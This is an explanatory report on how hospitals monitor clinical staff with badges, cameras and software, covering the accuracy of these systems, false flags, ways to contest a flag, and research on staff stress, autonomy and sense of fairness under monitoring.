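# How clinical staff respond to AI monitoring meant for patient safety

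## What the systems watch and who sees the results

A staff monitoring system is any technology that records or infers what clinical staff do. Hospitals install these systems mostly in the name of patient safety, to check that staff clean their hands, to review operations, or to find out who is taking controlled drugs. The systems are a form of electronic performance monitoring, in which employers use technology to observe, record and analyse how people do their jobs. Hand cleaning is the obvious target because infections travel on hands and staff often skip it. *Artificial intelligence for monitoring hand hygiene compliance in healthcare settings* (Lin, Lv and colleagues, 2026) cites a World Health Organization analysis that put average baseline compliance, the share of required occasions on which staff clean their hands, at 38.7%, with a range from 5% to 89%.

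In June 2020, a university hospital in Syracuse, New York, began using an electronic system to monitor hand hygiene. Nurses wore a 27-gram radio badge, separate from their identity badge. Plug-in sensors marked each room as patient space so the system could register when a nurse walked in, and the soap and hand rub dispensers detected her badge when she used them. Staff were required to clean their hands on entering and leaving, so the software counted each entry and exit as a "hand hygiene opportunity" and scored it as met or missed. The nurse got no signal either way. Her results went to a dashboard that the infection prevention team, unit managers and supervisors could open, but she could not. *Healthcare staff perceptions of an electronic hand hygiene monitoring system* (Elliott, Fetibegovic and colleagues, 2024) describes the system and what staff thought of it a year later. The survey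 received 1,273 complete responses, but the response rate was only 13.5%, so people with strong feelings about the badge may be overrepresented.

### The path of the data

The data went through five steps: capture, interpretation, linking to a person or ward, feedback, and storage. Other systems use much the same steps. Staff can usually see the capture, sometimes get the feedback, and see almost nothing of the other steps.

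Staff can see a badge, a dispenser or a dome on the ceiling, but they cannot tell from the hardware what the hospital collects with it. The Syracuse hospital also put its devices in the emergency departments, where it used them only for contact tracing, which means working out who has been near an infectious patient. A nurse could not have known from the equipment that the hospital scored her hand cleaning on one ward and not on another. One team in Lin and colleagues' review fitted 16 ceiling depth sensors across a hospital unit. These measure distance and produce no identifiable video, but from below they are easy to mistake for ordinary cameras.

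Software then has to turn the signal into an event. With badges, it can apply a fixed rule that records a miss if a badge is in the room and nobody presses the dispenser. Camera software has to work out which moving shape is a member of staff and whether her hands are rubbing together or folding a sheet, and it does so with a statistical model trained on labelled images. The term "AI system" fits only software that interprets data in this way. With either method, staff cannot see how the software reaches its result, and it can make mistakes without their knowing. If a nurse cleans her hands at a dispenser that has no sensor, the system may still record a miss. Respondents in Syracuse raised that worry, and nearly half (48%) did not think the system captured hand cleaning accurately.

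Whether a system records events by person or by group matters more than which sensor it uses. Individual data can be traced to one person, while group data are totals for a ward or team. A dispenser counter produces group data, and a named badge produces individual data. A hospital can switch from one to the other without changing the work on the ward. *Validation of a Badge-Based Automated Hand Hygiene Monitoring System* (Patel, Steele and colleagues, 2025) describes a University of Chicago trial of personal badges on four units, with automated group monitoring already in place. Cameras can produce either kind of data, depending on the design. Some developers remove faces by reducing each person to a moving skeleton before analysis, but nurses have to trust the hospital that this happens. Group data are not perfectly anonymous either, since a ward total from a night shift with two nurses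 is close to a personal score.

The feedback staff receive varies widely. *Sustained Health Care–Associated Infection Reduction Among Electronic Hand Hygiene Monitoring System Clients* (Genovesi, 2026), written by a BioVigil employee, reports that the company's badge prompts its wearer with colour, vibration and sound. In Syracuse, staff received feedback only if a manager passed it on, and 43% of staff on the monitored units had received any. *Changes in Alcohol-Based Handrub Usage Among Hospital Staff* reports that a Medicover hospital tracked its hand rub consumption between 2022 and 2024 and told staff nothing about it.

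Some results go to hospital leaders. The Leapfrog Group is a nonprofit that surveys US hospitals on safety. Its *U.S. Hospitals Are Making Dramatic Progress in Hand Hygiene* (2024) reports that 86.3% of the hospitals that gave hand hygiene data to their leaders also held those leaders accountable for it, through performance reviews or pay. A supervisor who discusses a nurse's score with her may therefore answer to someone whose pay depends on it, and the nurse is unlikely to know this.

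Storage is the step staff see least, and the one where an electronic system differs most from a human observer. Under the standard in The Leapfrog Group's *Factsheet* (2025), hospitals should check at least 100 hand hygiene opportunities per unit each month, or a minimum that depends on how busy the unit is. BioVigil's system logged 67.7 million opportunities in 25 hospitals during 2024, or nearly 20,000 per unit per month. When badges are linked to names, a record this large is close to a log of each person's shift. In Syracuse, 12.9% of those who listed weaknesses of the system mentioned that the hospital could monitor their location, and respondents wanted a much clearer account of what it did with the data.

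### The main types

Six types cover most of what hospitals use or test. Local set-ups vary, particularly in who receives the results.

| Type | What it senses | Can the hospital identify individuals? | Usual recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispenser counters | Each press, sometimes the volume of hand rub | No, ward totals only | Infection prevention team, ward manager |
| Location badges | Room entry and exit, position, dispenser use | Yes, by name | Infection prevention team, managers, supervisors |
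| Ward cameras with computer vision | Movement of bodies and hands, in ordinary or depth images | Depends on the design: ordinary video shows faces, depth images do not | Infection prevention team; in trials, the researchers |
| Operating room recorders (OR Black Box is one brand) | Video, sound and device data during surgery | Usually in the raw recording, unless software masks faces and voices | Surgical quality or research team |
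| Analysis of record and drug-cabinet logs | Who took out which drug, and what the chart accounts for | Yes, by login | Drug diversion staff or committee |
| Analysis of calls and speech | Call length, wording, tone of voice | Yes, by login | Call-centre managers |

*From “Gotcha” to Coaching* (Martonicz, 2026) describes location systems in which a single badge can give infection prevention teams information on hand hygiene, workflow and exposure to infectious disease.

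Drug monitoring uses existing records, so it needs no new sensor. A nurse logs in to an automated cabinet to take out an opioid, then charts how much she gave and how much she threw away. Diversion software, which looks for theft or misuse of drugs by staff, compares the cabinet's record with the chart and flags people whose figures don't add up or stand out from their colleagues'. The nurse never sees the comparison. The hospital's diversion team receives only a suspicion, which someone still has to investigate. Sean Gilman of Bluesight, which sells such software, says in Anesthesiology News that hospitals still need people to supply clinical context and conduct interviews.

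Call monitoring can include how nurses talk. In The Markup's *Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare* (2026), seven current and former advice nurses at the health company Kaiser Permanente say software tracks the length of their calls and tries to predict whether they are being unproductive. They also say AI has rated their empathy and tone of voice. Kaiser says that humans oversee its tools, that the tools support quality assurance, and that it does not use average call time to assess performance. It declines to give specifics about its internal systems, so nurses have little means of checking these claims.

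### Systems for patients that capture staff too

Some equipment monitors patients but also detects staff incidentally. Emory Healthcare, a US hospital group, uses laser sensors that detect the movements that come before a patient gets out of bed and alert the nurses. The sensor company's founder estimates that this gives 30 to 60 seconds of warning for some patients. Emory tried the sensors on one unit and then extended them to five more hospitals, according to Health Data Management's *Emory expanded AI fall alerts to five hospitals* (2026).

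The stated purpose is to prevent falls, not to judge nurses, but the time between an alert and a nurse's arrival can be measured. Health Data Management suggests that hospitals track measures of the response alongside the rate of falls, which is sensible if they want to know whether the sensor or the workflow around it made the difference. The same measures can show how fast each shift reacts.

Wells and Park (2026), in *AI Comes for Nursing*, describe Susan, a fictional nurse based on real nurses' experiences. A remote "virtual nurse" interrupts her and sends her to a patient at risk of falling. Susan never learns the virtual nurse's name or location. The scene is an illustration and doesn't show how often this happens. Still, anyone who installs a patient monitoring system should check whether it records anything about staff and, if it does, treat it as a staff monitoring system too.

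### How far each type is in routine use

Most hospitals still rely on people to monitor hand hygiene. Of the 2,149 US hospitals that answered Leapfrog's 2023 survey, 10% used electronic monitoring, up from 4.7% in 2020, while 92.4% used human coaches or observers. Leapfrog's standard requires coaches even where an electronic system is running. The 10% includes door counters, badges and cameras. The figure is three years old, so the present share could well be higher. *Changes in Alcohol-Based Handrub Usage Among Hospital Staff* names cost as a major barrier.

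AI versions are mostly still at the research stage. Lin and colleagues classify 33 of their 45 hand hygiene studies as laboratory or technical work, 11 as pilots, and only one, in a burn centre with 41 staff, as broader real-world use. In *Artificial intelligence for infection surveillance, risk stratification, and antimicrobial decision support*, Mustafa, Abu-Mahfouz and colleagues (2026) reviewed AI in hospital infection control more broadly and found only one staff-monitoring study among 39. None of the 39 explored what doctors or nurses thought helped or hindered the use of AI. Much of what can be said about reactions to AI monitoring is therefore based on older badges and counters.

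Drug-log software is much further along, though the figures come from companies that sell it. In Bluesight's *2025 Hospital Pharmacy Operations Report* (2025), software accounted for 42% of recent detections of drug diversion and colleagues' reports for 18%. In Wolters Kluwer's *Why drug diversion detection remains one of healthcare's most persistent patient safety gap*, 37.5% of respondents use AI tools to detect diversion and 71% use routine audits. These surveys are small. Wolters Kluwer (2025) questioned 200 people for the 2025 edition of its survey, all of them in nursing management or at director level or above.

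There seems to be no national count of operating room recorders, speech analysis systems or fall sensors. *AI joins the OR staff with an assignment*, published by the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), describes surgeons "testing" AI tools, which suggests trials more than routine use. The Kaiser account covers one employer, though it has about 1,000 unionised nurses in its call centres.

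Staff report far more tracking than the equipment figures suggest. According to a survey in *AI is making hospital nursing professionals feel watched* (Diaz, 2026), 65% of hospital nursing professionals report behavioural tracking. This need not contradict Leapfrog's 10%, since a hospital can track behaviour through phones, charts and schedules as well as dispensers. A manager therefore cannot tell from an equipment list how closely staff feel watched.

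### Five terms

The Hawthorne effect is a change in people's behaviour because they know they are being observed. For example, a doctor who notices an infection control nurse checking hand hygiene may use a dispenser he would otherwise have walked past. The effect strongly influences direct observation, in which a trained person watches and records on the ward. Lin and colleagues think AI monitoring may reduce the effect by being less intrusive, but they concede that staff who know about the system may still act differently.

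Perceived surveillance is what staff believe about who is watching them and why, whatever the system actually does. One of the Kaiser nurses took a call from an elderly woman who had just received a terminal cancer diagnosis. The nurse wanted to stay on the line and comfort her, but didn't because she feared it would hurt her monthly score. Kaiser says call time does not count toward the score, but whether or not that is so, the nurse's belief that it did changed how she handled the call.

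Psychological safety is the shared belief among members of a team that they can speak up or admit an error without being punished or humiliated. For example, a junior nurse tells the whole ward round that she has drawn up the wrong dose, and the consultant thanks her. Hospitals depend on this belief for incident reports, in which staff voluntarily describe errors, near misses and hazards.

A just culture is a policy of disciplining staff for reckless conduct but not for honest error. Suppose one nurse picks up the wrong one of two look-alike vials, and another skips the barcode scan night after night despite warnings. Under a just culture, the hospital moves the vials and disciplines only the second nurse. A monitoring log may record both cases only as failed checks, so someone has to investigate to tell them apart.

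Function creep is the use of a system or its data for purposes other than those the hospital introduced it for. The white paper behind Infection Control Today's *Beyond the Badge* (2026) promotes hand hygiene badges as a source of data for contact tracing and staffing decisions. It would be function creep if a hospital told its nurses that the badges were there to check hand cleaning, then a year later used the same records to decide how many nurses a ward needs. Using the badges for contact tracing in Syracuse was not function creep, because contact tracing was one of that system's purposes.

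## Checking accuracy before the system judges anyone

*Obstacles to the successful introduction of an electronic hand hygiene monitoring system* (Levin, Razon and colleagues, 2019) describes an intensive care unit in Jerusalem that gave its doctors and nurses electronic bracelets in October 2013 to monitor hand hygiene. The bracelet vibrated if the wearer entered or left a patient's area without cleaning their hands. The system texted staff their own compliance rates each week and sent managers a report with everyone's data each month. Staff were enthusiastic at first, but about three months later, 31 of the 41 who filled in a questionnaire complained that the system was inaccurate. The unit eventually removed it.

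The staff were right. Over 44 hours, an observer counted 613 hand hygiene opportunities and the system counted 372. Their hourly counts tended to rise and fall together (correlation 0.75). But the weekly compliance rates, which were the figures staff and managers received, had almost no correlation with the observer's (0.03, from 14 weekly figures).

Staff told the researchers that if the hospital was going to score them, they had a right to an accurate score. Levin and colleagues consider the reply that the purpose is to prevent infections, and even a rough reminder might do that. This is a reasonable defence of a private buzz on the wrist, but a poor defence of a monthly report to managers. A nurse usually knows whether she has just cleaned her hands, so she can check a flag against her memory, but her manager wasn't there and can't tell which flags are wrong. Each wrong flag also gives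 the nurse a reason to doubt the correct ones.

Most of the event-by-event evidence on errors comes from badges and bracelets like these. The evidence on AI cameras is newer and mostly concerns a narrower question.

### What the AI studies tested

The broadest source is the April 2026 scoping review by Lin and colleagues, which covers 45 studies, most of them early technical work. Of these, 24 (53.3%) used computer vision and 11 used wearable sensors. The review's best-known figures are 95% accuracy for "setting-specific" intensive care models and 56% for generalizable ones. Both come from a single study that used existing CCTV cameras in intensive care and collected 12,036 samples from eight nurses. The 95% model was tested on the hands of the same nurses it was trained on, while the 56% model had to work for anyone. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to palm size and washing habits.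 "Setting-specific" therefore understates the problem, because a model like this could fail on a new nurse in the same unit.

Other researchers have found a similar drop between easy and difficult recordings. *Hand-Washing Movement Recognition Based on Hand Skeleton Landmarks* (Ivanovs and Ivanova) describes models that were almost perfect on a small set of carefully performed hand washes. On a harder set, they scored 65% on a measure that gives each hand movement equal weight, and on real hospital videos they did little better than chance. Tracking the joints of the hand instead of using the raw picture raised the score on the harder set from 65% to 70.5%.

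A monitoring system can be much less accurate than one of its components. *Towards Vision-Based Smart Hospitals* (Haque, Guo and colleagues, 2017) describes a study in two hospitals that used depth sensors to follow people around a unit. The software correctly recognised whether someone was using a dispenser in 95.5% of test images, but it was 75% accurate at the whole task of detecting a person entering or leaving a room and judging whether she had cleaned her hands. When several people were near the dispenser, the software credited the person closest to the door, so a nurse could clean her hands and a colleague standing in the doorway would get the credit.

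Even the 75% is hard to interpret. The researchers tested the system on 351 entries and exits during one Friday lunch hour, when many visitors were present, and people cleaned their hands on only 64 of them (18%). A program that marked them all as misses would have been right 82% of the time. The researchers also simulated a badge-type rule that passed anyone who came within a metre of a door or dispenser. It was right 18% of the time, as expected for a rule that passes nearly everyone.

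The burn centre study is the largest test in routine care, but it measured hand hygiene compliance rather than the system's accuracy. The centre combined badges that turned green or red with dispenser sensors and cameras above the sinks. *Impacts of intelligent monitoring technology installation and additional modalities on hand hygiene* (Gurbuz, Das and colleagues, 2024) reports 15,202 cleans in 20,095 opportunities among 41 workers over eleven months. Human observers recorded 58.5% compliance before installation, based on 455 opportunities. The system recorded 71.2% after installation and 80.5% once the centre added measures such as training and weekly individual emails.

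The abstract reports no event-by-event check of the system against an observer. The measurement method also changed when the intervention began, so nobody can say how much of the first rise came from better hand cleaning and how much from the new method counting more generously. Lin and colleagues cite this study as evidence that AI monitoring gives rates about 12 points lower than manual observation, and therefore more realistic ones, but the burn centre's own figures show AI rates higher by about that amount.

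### Sensitivity, specificity and false flags

A single accuracy figure combines two kinds of error that matter to different people. In hand-hygiene monitoring, sensitivity is the share of missed cleanings that the system flags, and specificity is the share of proper cleanings that it doesn't flag. Low sensitivity is mainly a problem for patients, since missed cleanings go unnoticed, while low specificity is a problem for staff, who get flagged even though they cleaned their hands properly.

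*Electronic hand hygiene monitoring* (Gould, Lindström and colleagues, 2020) compared a badge system with an observer on a London medical ward, using 153 events that both recorded. The observer recorded 60 missed hand cleanings, and the system flagged 58 of them, a sensitivity of 97%. The observer also recorded 93 completed cleanings, but the system accepted only 70, a specificity of 75%. The other 23 were false flags, 28% of the system's 81 flags. The headline result, 84% agreement, makes the system sound more reliable than its flags were.

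The paper also reports a "true-negative rate" of 72%, but this is the share of flags that were correct, not the specificity. One of the four authors worked for the manufacturer. A hospital should ask any vendor for the raw counts of missed cleanings and completed cleanings, each split into flagged and not flagged, and calculate the percentages itself.

The share of flags that are false also depends on how often staff clean their hands. A hypothetical hospital might have 3,000 opportunities for hand cleaning in a shift and a system with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

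| True compliance | Real misses | Correct flags | False flags | All flags | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1,200 | 1,080 | 180 | 1,260 | 14% |
| 80% | 600 | 540 | 240 | 780 | 31% |
| 95% | 150 | 135 | 285 | 420 | 68% |

A manager who trusts a flag will usually be right when compliance is 60%, but wrong about two times in three when it is 95%. Flags become less credible as staff improve, even if the system's error rate stays the same, because there are far fewer real misses to find and many more cases of compliance to flag by mistake. The staff who have worked hardest at hand hygiene will therefore have the best grounds for saying that the system is wrong. For only one flag in ten to be false at 95% compliance, with sensitivity still at 90%, the system would need a specificity of about 99.5%.

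The same errors distort the ward's overall rate, but a hospital can correct for that. The flagged share is made up of real misses that the system caught plus cleans that it wrongly flagged. Rearranging this gives:

True miss rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the 95% example, the system flags 420 of 3,000 opportunities, or 14%. The formula gives (0.14 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.04 / 0.80, or 5%. Without the correction, the dashboard would show 86% compliance instead of 95%. If a ward improved from 60% to 95%, the dashboard would show a rise from 58% to 86%, understating its progress by a fifth.

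The correction works only for groups. It can show that a ward has about 150 real misses among its 420 flags, but not which ones they are. When misses are rare, a small error in specificity can also change the result a lot. If the true specificity were 87% instead of 90%, the same 14% flagged share would mean a miss rate of under 2%. If the formula gives a negative number, the hospital's figure for sensitivity or specificity is wrong, or its sample is too small.

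### Testing on the ward

A vendor's figures can't replace a local test. Levin and colleagues cite a badge system that was 88.5% accurate in a simulation but 50% during real care. Patel and colleagues' University of Chicago trial is a better model. They checked the system's accuracy on individual actions, then compared it with infection prevention staff in a behavioural phase. They reported the results unit by unit.

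The first step is to agree on what counts as an opportunity for hand hygiene. The World Health Organization lists five moments, including before touching a patient and after exposure to body fluids. The London system covered three of them, and the Jerusalem system recorded only entry to and exit from patient areas. The observer has to use the system's definition, as the Jerusalem observer did, or the test will count differences in definition as machine errors. Staff need to know the definition too. A badge system in Brazil, described in *Evaluating automatic hand hygiene monitoring systems*, recorded hand cleaning if the wearer used a dispenser within a minute of entering the patient zone, a limit that staff could not guess from looking at the badge.

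The test should then match individual events, because totals can agree by luck when false flags and overlooked misses cancel out. In the hypothetical hospital above, at 50% compliance, the system would overlook 150 real misses and wrongly flag 150 cleans as misses. Its total would be exactly right, even though one flag in ten would be false. A matching total gives some reassurance about a unit-level trend, but it does not show that the system was right about any particular nurse.

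The results should also include events the system missed. In London, the observer recorded 294 events, and the system missed 141 of them because the visit lasted under ten seconds or the person wasn't wearing a tag. The 84% agreement figure excludes these missed events.

Checking accuracy takes longer where compliance is already high, because there are fewer misses to observe. The London observer recorded about 14 events an hour. At that rate, seeing 100 real misses would take about 18 hours on a ward with 60% compliance and more than 140 hours on one with 95%. It is better to test early and to add scripted misses, in which a volunteer deliberately walks past the dispenser. Small samples also leave a lot of doubt. The London specificity of 75% was based on 93 cleans, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 66% to 83%.

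Staff may make fewer errors when they know they are being watched (the Hawthorne effect), so the share of flags that are false during the test may not hold on an ordinary day. Sensitivity and specificity are safer to carry over because they depend less on how often errors occur.

Human observers make mistakes too. When Haque and colleagues sent covert observers to the same unit as their sensors, one person working alone was right 63% of the time and a team of three was right 72% of the time. The lone observer made mistakes mostly because she couldn't watch the whole unit at once. A much better standard would be two observers covering a few beds, with a recording to settle disagreements where staff and patients have agreed to one.

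### Where the errors fall

The test needs to include the places and moments where the equipment is likely to make errors. Cameras can't see hands behind equipment, curtains or other people. In the intensive care study, soap foam and motion blur also hid hands from side-mounted cameras. Using several cameras can help, and Lin and colleagues report gains of 12% to 18% in recognition. In operating theatres, identical scrubs make it hard to tell staff apart. Software that detects hands by colour can fail when staff wear gloves. Wrist sensors may record writing or handling instruments as hand rubbing, which would hide a missed hand cleaning.

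Most designs work less well in shared rooms. In the London ward's four-bed bays, a nurse could trigger an opportunity by standing at the edge of a bed zone to talk, without touching anything. The accuracy of radar sensors, which don't take pictures, fell to between 68% and 75% when several people were present.

Dispenser counters don't single out individuals, but they can still lead a hospital to misjudge a shift. They record presses, not opportunities for hand hygiene, so the hospital has to compare the number of presses with an expected number. Lee, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Hand hygiene opportunities in neonatal intensive care*, counted opportunities in two units and found fewer per hour at night and more in shared rooms. If the hospital uses the same expected number for every shift, the night shift will look worse than it is.

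In an emergency, an accurate record may still mislead. If a nurse runs past the dispenser to reach a patient in cardiac arrest, the system will record the same kind of miss as it would for a nurse who walked past on a quiet afternoon. A better sensor won't fix this, so someone has to look at what was happening at the time.

Errors may also affect some staff more than others, but there is very little evidence on this. Lin and colleagues found few comparisons of performance between groups of staff, but they did find some worrying signs. One system that checked washing technique had difficulty with left-handed users. Earlier camera research had problems with skin colour, and a later system wasn't tested for those problems even though its developers cited them. The 95% and 56% figures suggest that errors could be most common for temporary staff, whom a locally trained model has never seen.

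Gaps in coverage create a different imbalance. Many of the people without tags in London were students, agency staff and junior doctors on short contracts. The system could not flag them, but it could flag permanent nurses at every bed. In the burn centre, doctors used their badges less over time. A ranking of professions at either site would therefore partly reflect who wore a tag or badge.

An average can hide differences in accuracy between groups. Suppose specificity is 90% overall, but 95% for one group and 85% for another. A careful person in the second group will get three times as many false flags as an equally careful person in the first. The hospital should calculate sensitivity and specificity separately by role, shift and type of room, and for permanent and temporary staff. Checking for differences by skin colour or handedness needs volunteers and scripted tests, since few wards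 will have enough events to show such differences. If a group is too small to test, the hospital doesn't know how accurate the system is for its members and should not score them individually.

### Contesting a flag

Nobody seems to have tested a procedure for challenging hand hygiene flags in a trial, so the requirements here are inferred from the errors above. A nurse first has to know that the flag exists, but nurses in Syracuse could not open the dashboard with their own results. Within a day or two, she also needs the time, the place, the rule the system applied and whatever the sensors recorded, because nobody can remember one doorway out of hundreds three weeks later.

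Privacy protection makes accuracy harder to check because depth images and moving skeletons leave less evidence that could clear someone. A badge log may show only that no dispenser signal was recorded, which also happens when a dispenser is broken. If the record can't settle the matter, the fair result is to delete the flag. The same should apply to software that scores tone of voice, as Kaiser's advice nurses describe, where there is no equipment like a dispenser to check.

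The reviewer should know the ward's work, have the power to correct the record, and not be the manager who receives the score. She should also see the system's local error rates before she looks at any case. Lin and colleagues warn of automation bias, in which people rely too heavily on a machine's output because it looks objective. Reviewing the video again does not guarantee accuracy either. In *Comparative analysis of personal protective equipment nonadherence*, twelve nurses who watched recordings spotted fewer lapses in protective equipment than an automated system did.

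In the 95% example, reviewing the 420 flags from one shift would take 14 hours at two minutes each. No hospital will do that, which is a strong reason not to send individual flags to managers. Some hospitals may prefer to act only on repeated flags. This removes random errors but not systematic ones. A nurse who always works beside a dispenser without a sensor will build up a convincing record of misses that never happened. Somebody should watch that room before anyone speaks to her about it.

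Successful challenges also provide data on the system's accuracy without extra testing. The hospital should log them by room, device and role. Wherever they cluster, it should stop scoring until it has found the fault and repeated the accuracy test.

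## Forecasting how staff will react

An accurate system can still make staff anxious or resentful, or lead them to neglect work that it doesn't measure. Hospitals have little direct evidence for predicting these reactions. Most research on monitored work comes from call centres, offices and university laboratories, and the few studies of clinicians mostly asked for opinions. Forecasters therefore have to draw on evidence from other workplaces and consider what would differ on a ward. They also have to separate what people say they would do from what they actually do.

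### What monitoring does on average

The broadest evidence comes from *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2023), which pooled the results of 94 samples with 23,461 people. It found no evidence that monitoring improves performance. Monitored people were more stressed whatever form the monitoring took, but they had better attitudes to work where the employer was open about the monitoring and kept it less invasive.

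Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance*, pooled 70 samples and reached the same conclusions about performance and stress. They also found slightly more counterproductive behaviour among monitored employees, such as working less than agreed or wasting the employer's resources. The two teams probably drew on many of the same studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent results would be.

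The table compares Siegel and colleagues' figures with those from a 2020 version of the Ravid analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, which covered 73 samples and 17,512 people. Each figure is a correlation between monitoring and the outcome, with its 95% confidence interval in brackets.

| Outcome | 2020 analysis (73 samples) | 2022 analysis (70 samples) |
|---|---|---|
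| Stress | 0.19 (0.15 to 0.23) | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) |
| Job satisfaction | −0.02 (−0.12 to 0.08) | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04) |
| Performance overall | 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.12) | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03) |
| Feeling that monitoring invades privacy | 0.34 (0.04 to 0.64) | Not analysed |
| Counterproductive behaviour | Not analysed | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.16) |

A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship. If monitoring made no difference to stress, a randomly chosen monitored worker would be more stressed than a randomly chosen unmonitored worker half the time. With groups of equal size, a correlation of 0.11 between monitoring and stress raises that to about 56%, and 0.19 raises it to about 61%. These shifts are small, but Siegel and colleagues point out that people may work under monitoring for hours a day over many years.

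Hospitals should expect the higher end of that range. Siegel and colleagues found no link between monitoring and stress in laboratory studies (0.00) but a correlation of 0.16 in workplaces. In one of the laboratory experiments, students spent five minutes putting wooden pegs in a box, with no job at stake.

The evidence that every form of monitoring raises stress is limited, though. In the 2020 analysis, the estimate for monitoring with an administrative or safety purpose was 0.16, but it came from four samples with 538 people, and the interval ran from −0.04 to 0.37. No study of monitoring meant purely to help staff develop had measured stress. A hospital can reasonably expect some extra stress, but nobody has shown that a private reminder causes as much as a score sent to a manager.

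Siegel and colleagues found that monitoring had a correlation of 0.27 with stress where the system gave feedback and −0.02 where it did not. The difference may mostly reflect who was studied, students or employees, because all 11 samples without feedback came from laboratories, while three of the four with feedback came from workplaces. It is therefore weak evidence that hospitals should keep monitoring results from staff.

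Design makes a clearer difference to attitudes. In 2020, Ravid and colleagues pooled studies that compared two kinds of monitoring, rather than monitoring with none, and found that more transparent monitoring had a correlation of 0.24 with better attitudes to work. In the two-worker comparison, the person under the more transparent system would have the better attitude about 64% of the time. Giving staff some control over how and when the system monitored them had the same correlation with better attitudes. More invasive monitoring, which tracks more things, ties the data to individuals or leaves staff less control, was correlated with worse attitudes (−0.17).

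A hospital that explains its monitoring system well can expect more goodwill from staff. It should not count on less stress or better work, because there were too few studies to show whether transparency affects either.

### Why findings on performance differ

The average effect can be near zero even if monitoring improves performance in some workplaces and worsens it in others, so a vendor reporting success and a union reporting failure could both be right. In Siegel and colleagues' analysis, the true effect on performance varied between samples with a standard deviation of 0.10, so most true effects would fall between about −0.2 and 0.2.

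Researchers also count different things as performance. The 2020 Ravid analysis found a small gain in task performance, meaning the core duties of a job (0.11), but none in extras such as helping colleagues (−0.01). The gain was larger (0.20) where the monitoring had an administrative or safety purpose, a category that includes police body cameras. That larger gain looks promising for hospitals, but the results behind it varied widely, and the bigger 2023 analysis did not support a general gain.

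Some studies address a different question. Bhave (2014), in *The Invisible Eye?*, compared more frequent monitoring with less frequent monitoring and found that call quality was better when less time passed between an employee's assessments. Call quality was also what the employer was assessing. Carroll (2006) looked only at monitoring used to give feedback and found a positive correlation with performance. In Siegel and colleagues' later analysis, the correlation for systems that gave feedback was 0.05, with an interval that included zero.

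Employees may also shift their effort towards whatever the system counts. Siegel and colleagues cite work by Stanton and Julian, who found that people concentrated on the monitored parts of a task and neglected the rest. On a ward, recorded hand cleaning might rise while something nobody measures gets worse, which could cancel the gain. The Kaiser nurse made this kind of trade when she cut short a call to protect her monthly score.

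Siegel and colleagues left out hand hygiene studies because cleaning one's hands is a single, well-defined behaviour, while most jobs consist of many. Their result is a reason to doubt a vendor who promises that monitoring will make staff better at their jobs in general, but it doesn't show whether badges or cameras can increase hand cleaning, which needs its own experiments.

### Loss of autonomy

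A hospital can't tell from averages which features of a system cause trouble, so it helps to know why staff react as they do. One explanation is that monitoring reduces autonomy, the sense of choosing one's own actions. Someone who expects a machine to misclassify what she does may start working in whatever way she thinks it will classify as correct.

Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, tested this with 117 participants at a US university. Groups met on a video call to think up themes for a theme park. The screen showed either a research assistant or an "AI Technology Feed" watching them. The AI was fake and was really just another account on the call. After three minutes, every group received the same written message to come up with more ideas. Participants then worked alone for five minutes on attractions for their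 park.

Participants who thought an AI was watching rated their autonomy at 3.91 out of 7, against 4.61 for those who thought a person was. They also produced 20% fewer ideas, averaging 6.2 each against 7.7. When invited to comment on the study, 11.7% of them criticised the surveillance, compared with none of the other group.

Lower autonomy helped explain the criticism but not the drop in ideas. Schlund and Zitek treat the drop as a form of resistance, though nerves or distraction would produce the same result. One participant in a similar experiment wrote that the AI made the task "more stressful and less creative". The study also had no unmonitored group, so it can't show how much harm either kind of monitoring did compared with none.

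Nurses and doctors have more autonomy to lose than someone listing theme park rides, because they constantly decide what to do first and when a rule doesn't fit the patient. A system that scores one narrow rule leaves most of those decisions unaffected, but one that also tracks location and call length affects far more of them. In the 2020 Ravid analysis, people felt less autonomous under more invasive monitoring (−0.22).

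### Help or control

People react better when they think the monitoring is meant to help them. In another of Schlund and Zitek's experiments, 814 adults imagined working in telephone sales. Some read that software would analyse a sample of their calls to evaluate them, and others read that it would do so to give them feedback for their development. The rest read the same two descriptions with a person in place of the software.

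| Who analyses the calls, and why | Autonomy (1 to 7) | Intention to quit (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Software, to evaluate | 2.49 | 5.20 |
| Software, to give feedback | 3.18 | 4.34 |
| Person, to evaluate | 2.85 | 4.92 |
| Person, to give feedback | 3.03 | 4.55 |

The purpose of monitoring mattered more when software did it than when a person did. Changing the purpose from evaluation to feedback raised autonomy by 0.69 points with software but only 0.18 with a person. Schlund and Zitek suggest that a person who monitors you to give feedback may still think less of you.

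Raveendhran and Fast (2021), in *Humans judge, algorithms nudge*, found a smaller effect of purpose. They asked 1,101 employed US adults to imagine wearing a smart badge that tracked their social interactions at work. Some read that the company would use the data only for the wearer's development, and others read that it would use the data for business and personnel decisions. Average acceptance was 3.05 out of 7 in the first group and 2.75 in the second, so acceptance was low even when the company promised to use the data only for development.

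All these figures come from participants saying how they would react to imaginary jobs, and they had no reason to doubt the descriptions they were given. Staff in a real hospital may remember earlier promises about data, and they can see where the results go. If a manager opens a dashboard of named scores every Monday, calling the system "supportive" is unlikely to persuade them.

### A sense of unfairness

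Monitoring can also seem unfair, either because the judgement is wrong or because staff had no say in it. Schlund and Zitek did not measure fairness, but an earlier version of their theme park experiment, with 157 students, comes close to testing it. Again, either a supposed AI or a research assistant rebuked every group after three minutes, however many ideas the group had produced. Afterwards, 30.9% of participants rebuked by the supposed AI criticised the surveillance, compared with 6.6% of those rebuked by the research assistant. Some comments were about accuracy. One student complained that the AI "monitor went off" while people were simply thinking.

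Part of that gap came from how the message was delivered. The assistant joined the call and spoke, while the AI sent text. In the experiment with 117 people, where both sent text, the gap in criticism was about half as large. The finding is still relevant to hospitals, because people may forgive a colleague's mistaken remark more readily than the same mistake from a machine. A count of false flags may therefore understate the harm they do.

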